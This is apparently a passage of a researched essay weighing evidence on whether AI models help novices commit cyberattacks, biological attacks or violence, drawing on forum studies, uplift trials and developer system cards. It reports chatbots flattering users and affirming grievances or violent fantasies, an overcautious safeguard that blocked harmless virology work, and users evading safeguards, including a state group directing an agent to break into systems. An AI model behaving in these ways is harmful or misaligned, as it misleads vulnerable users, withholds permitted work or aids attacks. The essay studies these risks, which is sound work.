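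Hughes and colleagues argue that a lack of technical skill was not what held back beginners in computer crime. Beginners can buy ready-made tools or get them free, and much of the work is administration and customer service. That fits the older sabotage cases that Keeney and colleagues examined, in which most attackers used fairly unsophisticated methods. Beginners also valued the company of other hackers, which a chatbot could not replace.

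*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the dark web forum Dread, divides fraud into six stages and reports that discussion of AI was concentrated in the capability-building stage. The stages where fraudsters carry out the crime and extract the proceeds contained only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000.

Safeguards may explain part of this result. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to open-weight models, which they found slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards made misuse difficult enough to keep it from growing. If so, the low uptake does not show that the models had little to offer, because companies may have blocked access to some of their capabilities. Better open-weight models could then increase uptake.

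The researchers could also see only forums that anyone can join. Organised gangs may behave differently, and a person with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues answer that useful methods normally go on sale on these forums eventually, and they found no such market. The argument is reasonable, but it applies better to methods that people can package and sell than to a private conversation with a chatbot that helped one person.

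### What Anthropic saw in banned accounts

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, can see the requests users send to the chatbot, which researchers who study forums cannot. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's behaviour to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, then gave it a risk score out of 100. They assigned up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how far the model and its interface could enable the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage.

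Two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to write malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into, which is harder and more dangerous. But the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second six.

Anthropic's figures on skill seem to count against this view. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the other components. Anthropic interprets this to mean that AI can now carry out advanced steps for people who could not do them alone.

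The data do not quite establish that. A list of techniques shows what people asked Claude to help with, but not how well it worked, and a beginner may ask for help with sixteen techniques and succeed at none. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and tool use, which may be a rough measure. Guru and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell what the same people would have managed with the ready-made tools on the forums.

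The rise in risk is uncertain too. The analysts chose accounts for which they had enough detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score also includes the model's capabilities, so it could rise because Claude improved, even if the users' own abilities did not change. That would still be a reason to worry, but it would not show that beginners had become more successful.

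The two studies also covered somewhat different technology. Four-fifths of the banned accounts had used Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, while much of the forum discussion was about chatbots that give advice or produce code to copy. In the most serious case, a state-sponsored group had Claude Code break into government and infrastructure systems in several countries, with people making only a few important decisions. The group used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did, but had built software that let the model carry out one step after another. Building that software took skill, so the case fits the forum researchers' view that AI mostly helps people who are already capable.

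All this evidence predates the newest models, so sceptics could be right about the models studied so far but wrong about later ones. Kenney did his fieldwork in 2007, and most of the decade behind the 80% figure had passed before ChatGPT existed. The forum researchers found nobody using AI to discover new software weaknesses, but Guru and colleagues describe a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as approaching the best human researchers at that task.

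Still, if better models were about to make beginners competent, some sign of it should have appeared as the models improved. Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to July 10, 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. Coding with Claude became ordinary on the forums from January onwards, but beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it, and people who finished a project often said that they could not make money from it.

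## The view that the conversation matters more than the information

The argument over practical help is about a person's chance of success. Some researchers think a chatbot matters more for its effect on a person's resolve, which would change the share of people who try. If so, a chatbot could do harm without giving any useful information, by making the dismissed technician surer that the employer deserves it, or it could prevent harm by making the technician less sure.

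### The closed loop

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, raises concerns about *closed-loop conversations*, in which one person talks to a chatbot privately and at length, with nobody else interrupting. The person doesn't get what the report calls social moderation, the informal correction that comes from others who disagree or show what they won't tolerate. Extremist forums also feed grievances, but their members quarrel with one another.

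Suppose the technician tells a chatbot at two in the morning that they would like to wreck the company's system. A friend who heard that might look alarmed, or call the next day to check on them, but the chatbot does neither. The technician has now expressed the wish without alarming anyone, which makes it easier to repeat.

The chatbot then takes the technician's side. It may advise against sabotage but still agree that the dismissal was a betrayal, even though it has heard only one account. Varga points out in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (2026) that most people with radical opinions never act on them, partly because family, friends and colleagues push back. If a chatbot keeps agreeing, the grievance can grow without that resistance.

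The next step is rehearsal, in which the technician asks for a story about an engineer who brings down a company and gets away with it. Safeguards will probably allow this because novelists often ask for such stories, but the technician now has one in which revenge succeeds. Varga argues that each session starts where the last one ended, so the user doesn't notice how far the conversation has moved.

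In a lawsuit over the February 2026 shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the husband of one victim alleges that ChatGPT wrote stories and a screenplay in which the suspect, Jesse Van Rootselaar, tortured and killed people, and that these fed her impulses (Seal, 2026, *ChatGPT Told Alleged Canada Mass Shooter She'd Be 'Worshipped'*). But she asked for the stories, so they may only show a fixation she already had.

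Doubt fades partly because the chatbot returns the ideas to the technician in the technician's own words. People can learn to distrust a recruiter, but Varga thinks beliefs formed this way feel like the person's own reasoning, so there is no outside influence to reject. Practical answers may have a similar effect. A specialist in threat assessment, the work of judging whether someone is moving toward violence, described about half a dozen recent cases to Mother Jones (2026). The specialist said the people involved were insecure and that getting technical information from a chatbot gave them "a feeling of power". If that is right, an answer that gave no uplift because a search engine had the same facts could still strengthen someone's resolve, and a trial that measured only performance would miss this effect.

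Finally, the technician withdraws from people who would object, so a larger share of what the technician hears comes from the chatbot. Leiden University (2026) reports a similar worry from a researcher named Ziemer that people who process their emotions mainly with a chatbot may never learn to have difficult conversations with each other.

Much of this is inference. Varga, whose company developed a system for monitoring conversations with AI, says that some of the mechanisms rest on documented properties of chatbots, while others extend older ideas about radicalisation. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds growing evidence that chatbot use is correlated with emotional and relational harms, but little evidence that particular design features cause them across the population. A person could also become fixated and lose friends first, then turn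 to a chatbot because it still answers.

The effect may also be very rare. In their CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian caution that most socially isolated people never become terrorists. Allen (2025), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, compares chatbots with films and novels that a few disturbed people have taken as a cue for violence. John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan, was obsessed with *Taxi Driver*, which many other people watched without harm. Allen thinks radicalisation by chatbot is exceedingly rare but far more likely than radicalisation by film, because a chatbot, unlike a film, adapts its replies to the user. Allen gives no figures to support this judgement, but chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so even a very rare effect could matter.

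### Why a chatbot would agree

The closed loop depends on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Developers can cause sycophancy by accident when they train a model on people's approval. They show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and fit a scoring formula that predicts their choices. Then they train the model to write replies that score well.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this makes a model agree more with false beliefs. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name for this kind of training.) With gentle training, agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. With harder training, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can be enough. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies another, their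 result reduces to:

**odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(pressure × score gap)**

Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60 times in 100. Under the usual model of such choices, the score gap is the logarithm of 60/40, so each unit of training pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that agreed with a false belief 30% of the time would then agree 39% of the time after one unit of pressure and 68% after four. If it had started at 1%, four units would bring it to only 5%. So training can turn a mild preference among raters into frequent agreement, but mostly on questions where the model already gave both kinds of answer. Those may well include whether an employer deserves revenge, but not what temperature water boils at.

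Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In a small trial before the release, users had seemed to like the new version.

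Raters do not always prefer flattery, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human ratings at Meta. The preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable, and this margin was often largest where the user was right. But the datasets differed sharply on mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, which include many grievances. For these claims, users voting on a public website favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries for a study of diverse values favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Sycophancy therefore depends partly on whom developers ask for ratings and how they ask, both of which developers can change.

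### Memory and companions

Many chatbots now remember details from earlier conversations. The technician doesn't have to explain the dismissal again, and the chatbot may treat the technician's version as settled. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier personal conversation also raised it, even when the conversation came from a different invented user. A long stretch of neutral text slightly lowered it, so length alone doesn't seem to be the cause. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in its own product in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

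AI companions, which companies design for emotional intimacy, might strengthen the effect. Agreement may carry more weight when it comes from something the user regards as a partner, and the user has a reason to keep the relationship going. *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* adds that these products appeal to the isolated and aggrieved people from whom lone attackers tend to come. According to Varga, Jaswant Singh Chail exchanged roughly 5,000 messages with a Replika companion before he went to Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Dukić and colleagues say the chatbot never explicitly advocated terrorism but affirmed the fantasy that led him there. They also note that ordinary chatbots have been acquiring memories and customisable personalities, so the two kinds of product are becoming more alike.

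### The chatbot as a restraint

At two in the morning, the technician may have nobody else to tell. Elliot Taylor founded ThroughLine, a company that AI developers hire to connect users in crisis with helplines. He says in Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) that people in distress share things online that they are too embarrassed to say to a person. A chatbot told such things can refuse to help, which at least gives the technician's anger time to pass. It can also argue with the technician, calm them and suggest a helpline. Unlike a friend, it will not get tired or offer to take part.

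Defenders of chatbots can add that sycophancy is a fault of particular models, which developers can correct. Even Dukić and colleagues, who make the fullest case for the closed loop, think that chatbots could help with prevention if people supervise them and independent researchers evaluate the results. Researchers writing for GNET, a network that studies extremists' use of technology, are exploring chatbots that move people from online conversations to help offline. A chatbot's effect also depends on whom the person would otherwise talk to. It may be a poor substitute for sensible friends, but even a bland reply could be an improvement for someone whose only other audience is a forum that cheers violence.

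Taylor thinks that ending the conversation can make things worse, because nobody learns what the person said and the person may still have no support. A California bill, as described by the California State Assembly, would require companion chatbots to urge a user to seek human support, and to give a crisis line number, if the user credibly states an intent to harm. ThroughLine is working on a referral tool for violent extremism, but in April 2026 it had no release date, and Taylor had not decided whether the tool might alert the authorities. Taylor has a commercial interest in referrals.

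A conversation with a chatbot also leaves a record, while a spoken remark to a friend remains only in the friend's memory. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* observes that AI systems may encounter signs of violent planning before anyone has made a public threat or the police know of a risk.

OpenAI had such a record in the Tumbler Ridge case. Its automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and staff debated whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another, as Mother Jones reports. OpenAI has since said it would now refer such an account to the police.

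The number of users makes this difficult. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million users. Suppose one in a million is planning an attack, and a detector catches 90% of those people but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. Among 800 million users, it would find 720 planners and wrongly flag about 800,000 people.

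The benefits of confiding and of keeping a record also conflict. *Digital Confessions* (2024), a study of how willingly people tell chatbots intimate things, found that perceived anonymity was the only factor that directly affected how much they revealed. If users learn that companies report threats, those with the most to hide may stop confiding or switch to an open-weight model that keeps no record a company can read.

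### What each side takes for granted

Both sides assume that talk can change an intention to do harm. Such intentions may often be weak. Brian Hicks, who led a survey of more than 7,000 adults, says in Michigan Medicine's *Survey reveals new data that may help firearm injury prevention* that most people who think about shooting someone don't act on it. HealthDay reports that about a fifth of the people who had such thoughts were open to handing their gun to somebody else in a crisis. But an intention can fade even if talk can't change it, and a chatbot will then seem to have calmed people who would have calmed down anyway.

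Researchers could randomly assign people with a fresh but minor grievance to a chatbot that agrees, one that argues, or one that discusses something else. If all three groups wanted revenge equally a month later, that would count against both sides. If only the agreeing chatbot had an effect, the closed-loop argument would survive and the hope of talking people out of violence would look weaker. (Even then, a grudge against a landlord may not behave like a plan to kill, and nobody could ethically run the experiment on people with such plans.)

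Defenders of chatbots expect the technician to feel better after an hour of angry venting and go to bed, while critics think the technician has been rehearsing. Feeling better wouldn't show which side is right, since a person can also grow calmer because they have made up their mind. A researcher would have to measure anger and resolve separately, and again some days later. The evidence would count against the relief theory if users came back with more specific plans than similar people who had kept their anger to themselves, and against the rehearsal theory if users came back less often and asked fewer practical questions. A third group who wrote in a private diary would help show whether the chatbot's replies matter or only the writing.

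The remaining disagreement is over whether a chatbot replaces human contact or adds to it. Defenders assume that the technician would otherwise have told nobody. *Digital Confessions* gives this assumption limited support because its participants told chatbots and people equally intimate things, though a criminal plan is riskier to share than an intimate secret. Chatbots can also lead to more human contact. In interviews described by PsyPost, some users said that chatbots had helped them open up to others.

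Records of the same people's contacts before and after they began confiding in a chatbot would test both assumptions. If they kept seeing and confiding in their friends as before, the claim that chatbots isolate people would be weaker. The opposite claim would be weaker if people who used to tell a friend about their violent thoughts now told only the chatbot, because the friend could no longer step in.

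## Chatbot against search engine in controlled trials

Researchers have tested whether chatbots improve people's performance far more directly than whether chatbots change how determined people are to act. In a controlled trial, they usually divide volunteers at random, give one group language models and the internet, give the other only the internet, and count how many people in each group complete the task. Hadley's pilot benchmark compared texts, but a trial also captures what people forget to ask, what they misread and the mistakes they make in hands-on work.

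The earliest trials covered planning on paper. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI tested 100 people on questions about biological threats and found at most a mild, non-significant gain from GPT-4. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model. Both studies date from 2024, and Soice and colleagues had studied similar planning tasks in 2023. These early studies are now mostly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's.

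### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the largest public one in a physical laboratory. The tasks together modelled how a scientist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and did not join up into a working whole. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

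Before being randomly assigned to a group, all participants took safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to choose the right supplies from an inventory that also listed useless ones, and they could repeat a task as often as they liked. The chatbot group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including GPT-5 once it came out in August 2025. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

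The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Two other tasks tested measuring skills. In the table, people who dropped out count as failures.

| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with chatbots too |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
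| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

The last row, with its four people against five and its ratio of 0.79, is the result that the researchers had named in advance as the one that counted. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several AI companies founded, helped to fund the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.)

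### How much 153 people can show

The 95% confidence interval around that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the result. If the true success rate for people with only the internet is 6.6% (5 in 76), the rate for people with chatbots could be anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%. The trial therefore does not rule out that chatbots cut success by three-quarters or that they double it, but it does count against a tripling. To reach statistical significance, the chatbot group would have needed about 13 successes instead of four.

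Before the trial, the researchers had assumed that chatbots would raise success from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of about 2.1. Experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, a ratio of 2.25. Both ratios fall inside the trial's interval for the ratio, so the trial cannot rule them out. However, the interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse to 6.9 points better, which excludes both the rise of about 22 points that the researchers had assumed and the 15 points that the forecasters predicted. The forecasters were wrong about how many novices would finish, with or without help, but they may still have been right about the proportional effect.

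So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a small effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it would have had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if chatbots doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if they tripled them.

The researchers also fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimate that a novice with a chatbot and the internet is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice with the internet alone. If 20 in 100 people could manage a task with the internet, about 28 could manage it with a chatbot as well. The interval around the estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%.

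That result is suggestive, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they already knew that few people had finished. The estimate also uses results from tasks where many people succeeded to draw conclusions about tasks where hardly anyone did. For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a lower estimate of 1.32.

The chatbot group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the chatbot group than of the search engine group reached every step except the last one in assembling DNA. These 21 results are not independent, because only people who passed the earlier steps of a task could reach the later ones. For each task as a whole, the estimated probability that chatbots helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%.

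People with chatbots also successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. With another two months, more of them might have finished the whole sequence, or they might have reached the same hard step sooner and got stuck there like everyone else.

Participants with chatbots sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with chatbots came to think the chatbots had helped them less, while those without chatbots came to think they were missing out on more by not having one. The heaviest chatbot users did not do detectably better at growing cells than the lightest.

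### Biology on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, also publishing in February 2026, got a very different result using tasks that people could complete entirely on a computer. The tasks were eight sets of biology problems, including coding exercises with simulated equipment and questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. People had 1.5 to 13 hours for each task. The models, which included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

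Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times "more accurate", and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of the two accuracy rates.

The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. At 5% accuracy there are 5 right answers for every 95 wrong ones, so the odds are 5/95, or 0.053. At 17% they are 17/83, or 0.205. The ratio of the two odds is about 3.9, close to the published 4.16 (5% and 17% are rounded figures). Accuracy itself rose by a factor of 3.4 (17/5).

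The odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies are fairly close here only because right answers were rare in both groups. If people had started at 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean an accuracy of 81% with a model, only 1.6 times as high. The interval around 4.16 runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which from a starting point of 5% means an accuracy between 12% and 27%. The gain is large even at the bottom of that range, but novices with some of the best models of mid-2025 still got more than four in five answers wrong.

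The group without models did very badly. On several of the tests, participants had to pick out every true statement from a list. Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time, and longer lists are much harder to guess. On a test of practical virology problems in this format, novices with only the internet scored 5%, novices with models scored 28%, and experts with the internet but no models scored 22%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

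These results come from 57 people. Ten of them, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered the written questions, with models for some tasks and without them for others. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability, and the ten answered many questions. But ten people are a small sample of how novices use chatbots, and on most tests only two people attempted each question.

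The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and they typically did one coding task each. About 15 people attempted each task, so each comparison had about seven or eight people per group. On one task, the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. With 15 people, those averages would be consistent with 7 of 9 people succeeding with models and 1 of 6 without. A difference that large probably isn't due to chance, though chance could easily have affected its exact size.

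### Why the results differ

The obvious explanation is that Zhang's participants had to produce text, while Hong's had to produce living cells. A person can copy a chatbot's answer into a form without understanding it. In Zhang's study, about 80% of the participants with access to models asked for direct answers at some point, and their written responses had the lists and connecting phrases typical of model output. The study therefore partly measured the quality of the models' answers, which participants passed on. Copying an answer is not enough to grow cells, because much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge.

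That explanation is probably right but incomplete, because it doesn't fit the results of the individual laboratory tasks. If manual skill were the only obstacle, chatbots should have helped least with growing cells, which takes clean technique and a trained eye. They seem to have helped most there. They gave no visible help with assembling DNA, although much of that task is working out on a screen which pieces and supplies to use. According to Hong and colleagues, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People with chatbots first requested materials sooner, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as everyone else.

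It also matters whether the model was right and whether a novice could tell. The standard instructions for growing cells are well known, and a person who gets them wrong sees the cells die, but a wrong DNA sequence looks just like a right one until the test results come back.

The internet groups also had very different amounts of time across the trials. In the eight-week trial, people could watch videos, fail and try again, and 55% of those without chatbots learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder for beginners. In Zhang's study, people without models hardly improved their scores during the hours they spent on a question. A chatbot's advantage may be largest in the first few hours and shrink as people without one catch up.

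The studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each question separately, while Hong's main result required three successes in a row. In Hong's study, a chatbot user who grew the cells and produced the virus but made one error in the DNA counted as a failure.

One of Zhang's tasks supports the sceptics. On a long virology design problem, people with models scored 0.534 and people without them scored 0.582, which is no real difference. The result needs some caution because the researchers left out part of the instructions by mistake. In this task alone, they had also given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suggest turned a search into a reading exercise and so removed most of what a model could add. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right source. A chatbot would then matter much more to someone who doesn't know where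 to look than to someone whose organisation already has the key documents.

### Attacks on practice computers

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, who included novices and people with technical backgrounds, had eight hours to try to complete three "attack chains", each a series of linked steps for breaking into a practice system. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. A chatbot ought to help more with hacking than with laboratory work, because hacking is largely done by typing.

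AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole attack. The estimates were generally not significant at any skill level, and almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

Eighteen extra successes per hundred attempts would matter a great deal if the figure were reliable, but a gap that size can come from a handful of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of 40 novices succeeded without AI and 19 of 40 with it. The difference would be 17.5 points, with a confidence interval from roughly 4 points worse to 39 points better. Aguirre and colleagues therefore call the evidence for larger gains among novices limited. They also call the evidence on speed limited. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as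 fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was significant. Comparing only the people who finished is also a problem because AI may have changed who finished.

Novices gained the most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some basic skills or motivation to continue, more than a steady advantage at every step. Similarly, in the laboratory trial, more of the chatbot group started each task and got partway through it. Completion scores mostly don't measure this kind of help. Outside a trial, it might keep a beginner working on something they would otherwise have given up.

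Safeguards hindered people but did not stop them. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up messages.

### When the model does the task

A month later RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to the agent Claude Code, running on two Claude models from early 2026, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used plain instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

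These included the challenges that nearly all of the human participants had failed. Many of the participants had a chatbot, and some had a background in cybersecurity.

To see why the change is so abrupt, consider what has to go right when a model only advises. The person must ask a useful question, the model must answer correctly, and the person must carry out the answer without a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice asks well 70% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and the novice follows the answer correctly 60% of the time. The chance of getting through one step is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 38%. For an attack with five steps, it is 0.38⁵, or less than 1%. An agent with the same knowledge needs no questions and does its own typing, so its chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The model has not become any cleverer, but the weak links are gone. (In practice, people and agents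 can both retry a failed step. Agents do it faster.)

Zhang and colleagues had already seen signs of this. On several of their tests, the models alone did better than novices using them. In a test of molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with models scored 25%. Those novices would have roughly doubled their score by pasting each question into the best model and copying its answer. Novices scored lower than the models because they doubted good answers or didn't ask for them.

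A chatbot's high score on an expert exam may be a poor guide to what a novice could do with it, as the laboratory trial showed. Tests are a much better guide to what a user can achieve when the model works alone, as an agent that a novice can start with one sentence. The novice's own skill then matters less, so uplift should be greatest for the people who had the least skill to begin with.

Agents can also increase the number of attempts. An hour of waiting and a bill of a few dollars put off far fewer people than eight hours of frustrating work, and one person can run several agents at once.

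A chatbot could advise the dismissed technician but could not supply a way into the employer's systems. An agent might find one by itself if the employer had left a known weakness unrepaired. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will very soon be able to exploit many systems with known, unrepaired weaknesses, if they can't already. Beginners used to need attack programs written by a skilled programmer, but Claude Code can write and run them on request.

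RAND's own researchers operated the agent in the retest, so it was not another human trial. They inferred from the simplicity of the instructions that novices could do the same. This is reasonable, but a novice would still have to install the program, notice when it has stalled and know what to ask for. The agent also used newer models than the trial participants had, so the retest changed both the models and how they were used. To separate the effects, RAND would need to give one group of novices the 2026 models as a chatbot and another group the same models as an agent. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, so its time and cost understate the work involved.

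The practice systems also had known weaknesses, and nobody was watching them. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may help defenders too, which tests without defenders leave out. A company's security team could notice an intrusion and stop it halfway. Hughes and colleagues found that beginners on criminal forums who finished a project often could not make money from it, and an agent that breaks into a computer does not solve that problem.

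In biology, an agent can do the design work and the data analysis, but a person still has to handle the cells. One of Zhang's coding tasks involved controlling simulated laboratory robots, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold once people connect models to equipment that automates laboratory work. Until such equipment is easy to get, the change from models that advise to models that act should matter much more for computer crime than for biological weapons.

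### Newer models and the developers' thresholds

Both biology studies used models from the first eight months of 2025, which AI companies have since replaced several times. No public laboratory trial of similar size seems to have used a newer model. Most of the more recent trials come from Anthropic, which tests its own models before releasing them.

*Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) surveyed seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. It ran more biology uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and later another for Claude Mythos Preview. These trials measure written plans, so they resemble Zhang's study more than Hong's.

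Anthropic uses such trials, along with automated tests and expert opinion, to assess its models against two thresholds. A model at the lower threshold, CB-1, could give significant help with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, the question at CB-2 is whether a model would let a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised experts it would otherwise need.

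Anthropic now routinely treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, as in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. CB-2 has become harder to rule out. Mythos Preview fell short of it for fairly plain reasons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment, the model tended to over-engineer its plans and was bad at telling which were feasible. By June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 called the decision "a much less clear judgment" and accepted that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, again placed the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

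In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR made a related complaint about the Mythos 5.1 decision, that most of the evidence came from evaluations that take a lot of human work. Such evaluations are slow, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also revised the CB-2 threshold over the summer, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so verdicts from before and after the change may not be fully comparable.

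Anthropic considers its models capable of significant help with known weapons, although the best laboratory trial found no significant effect. This is partly because the models are about a year newer than those in the trial. Researchers and developers also use different standards of proof. A researcher reports an effect only when the data would be surprising without one, while a cautious developer applies safeguards unless it can show that the danger is absent. A trial that cannot exclude a doubling does not show that, so both can be right about the same evidence. A statement that a model has reached CB-1 is therefore a judgement about risk, not a measurement of how many more people would succeed.

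The thresholds also describe what a model can do with its safeguards removed, which is not what most customers get. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In the earlier Fable 5, questions that set off the safeguards were switched to a less capable model. Many of these questions were harmless, and in August the company cut the number of switches by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

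### From volunteers to offenders

Hong's participants used models with the safety filters switched off. The trial therefore probably overstates how much those models would help someone with an ordinary account. It may be a fair guide for someone who uses an open-weight model of similar ability or has found a way around the filters.

Zhang and colleagues argue that safeguards are easy to get around, citing the 89.6% of participants with models who gave no sign of difficulty overcoming them. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from a language model that searched participants' written comments for complaints, so anyone who didn't mention safeguards was counted as having no difficulty. About a quarter of the participants with models did mention a refusal. The questions were also exam problems, which a biology student might ask for good reasons.

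The ready-made laboratory is a larger difference between the trial and real life. Suppose a chatbot raises the success rate in such a laboratory from 10% to 15%, but only one in fifty would-be offenders could set one up. The success rate among all would-be offenders would rise only from 0.2% to 0.3%. If the chatbot also doubled the chance of setting up the laboratory, the rate would reach 0.6%, three times the starting figure. The trial could not detect help with setting up a laboratory because it gave every participant one.

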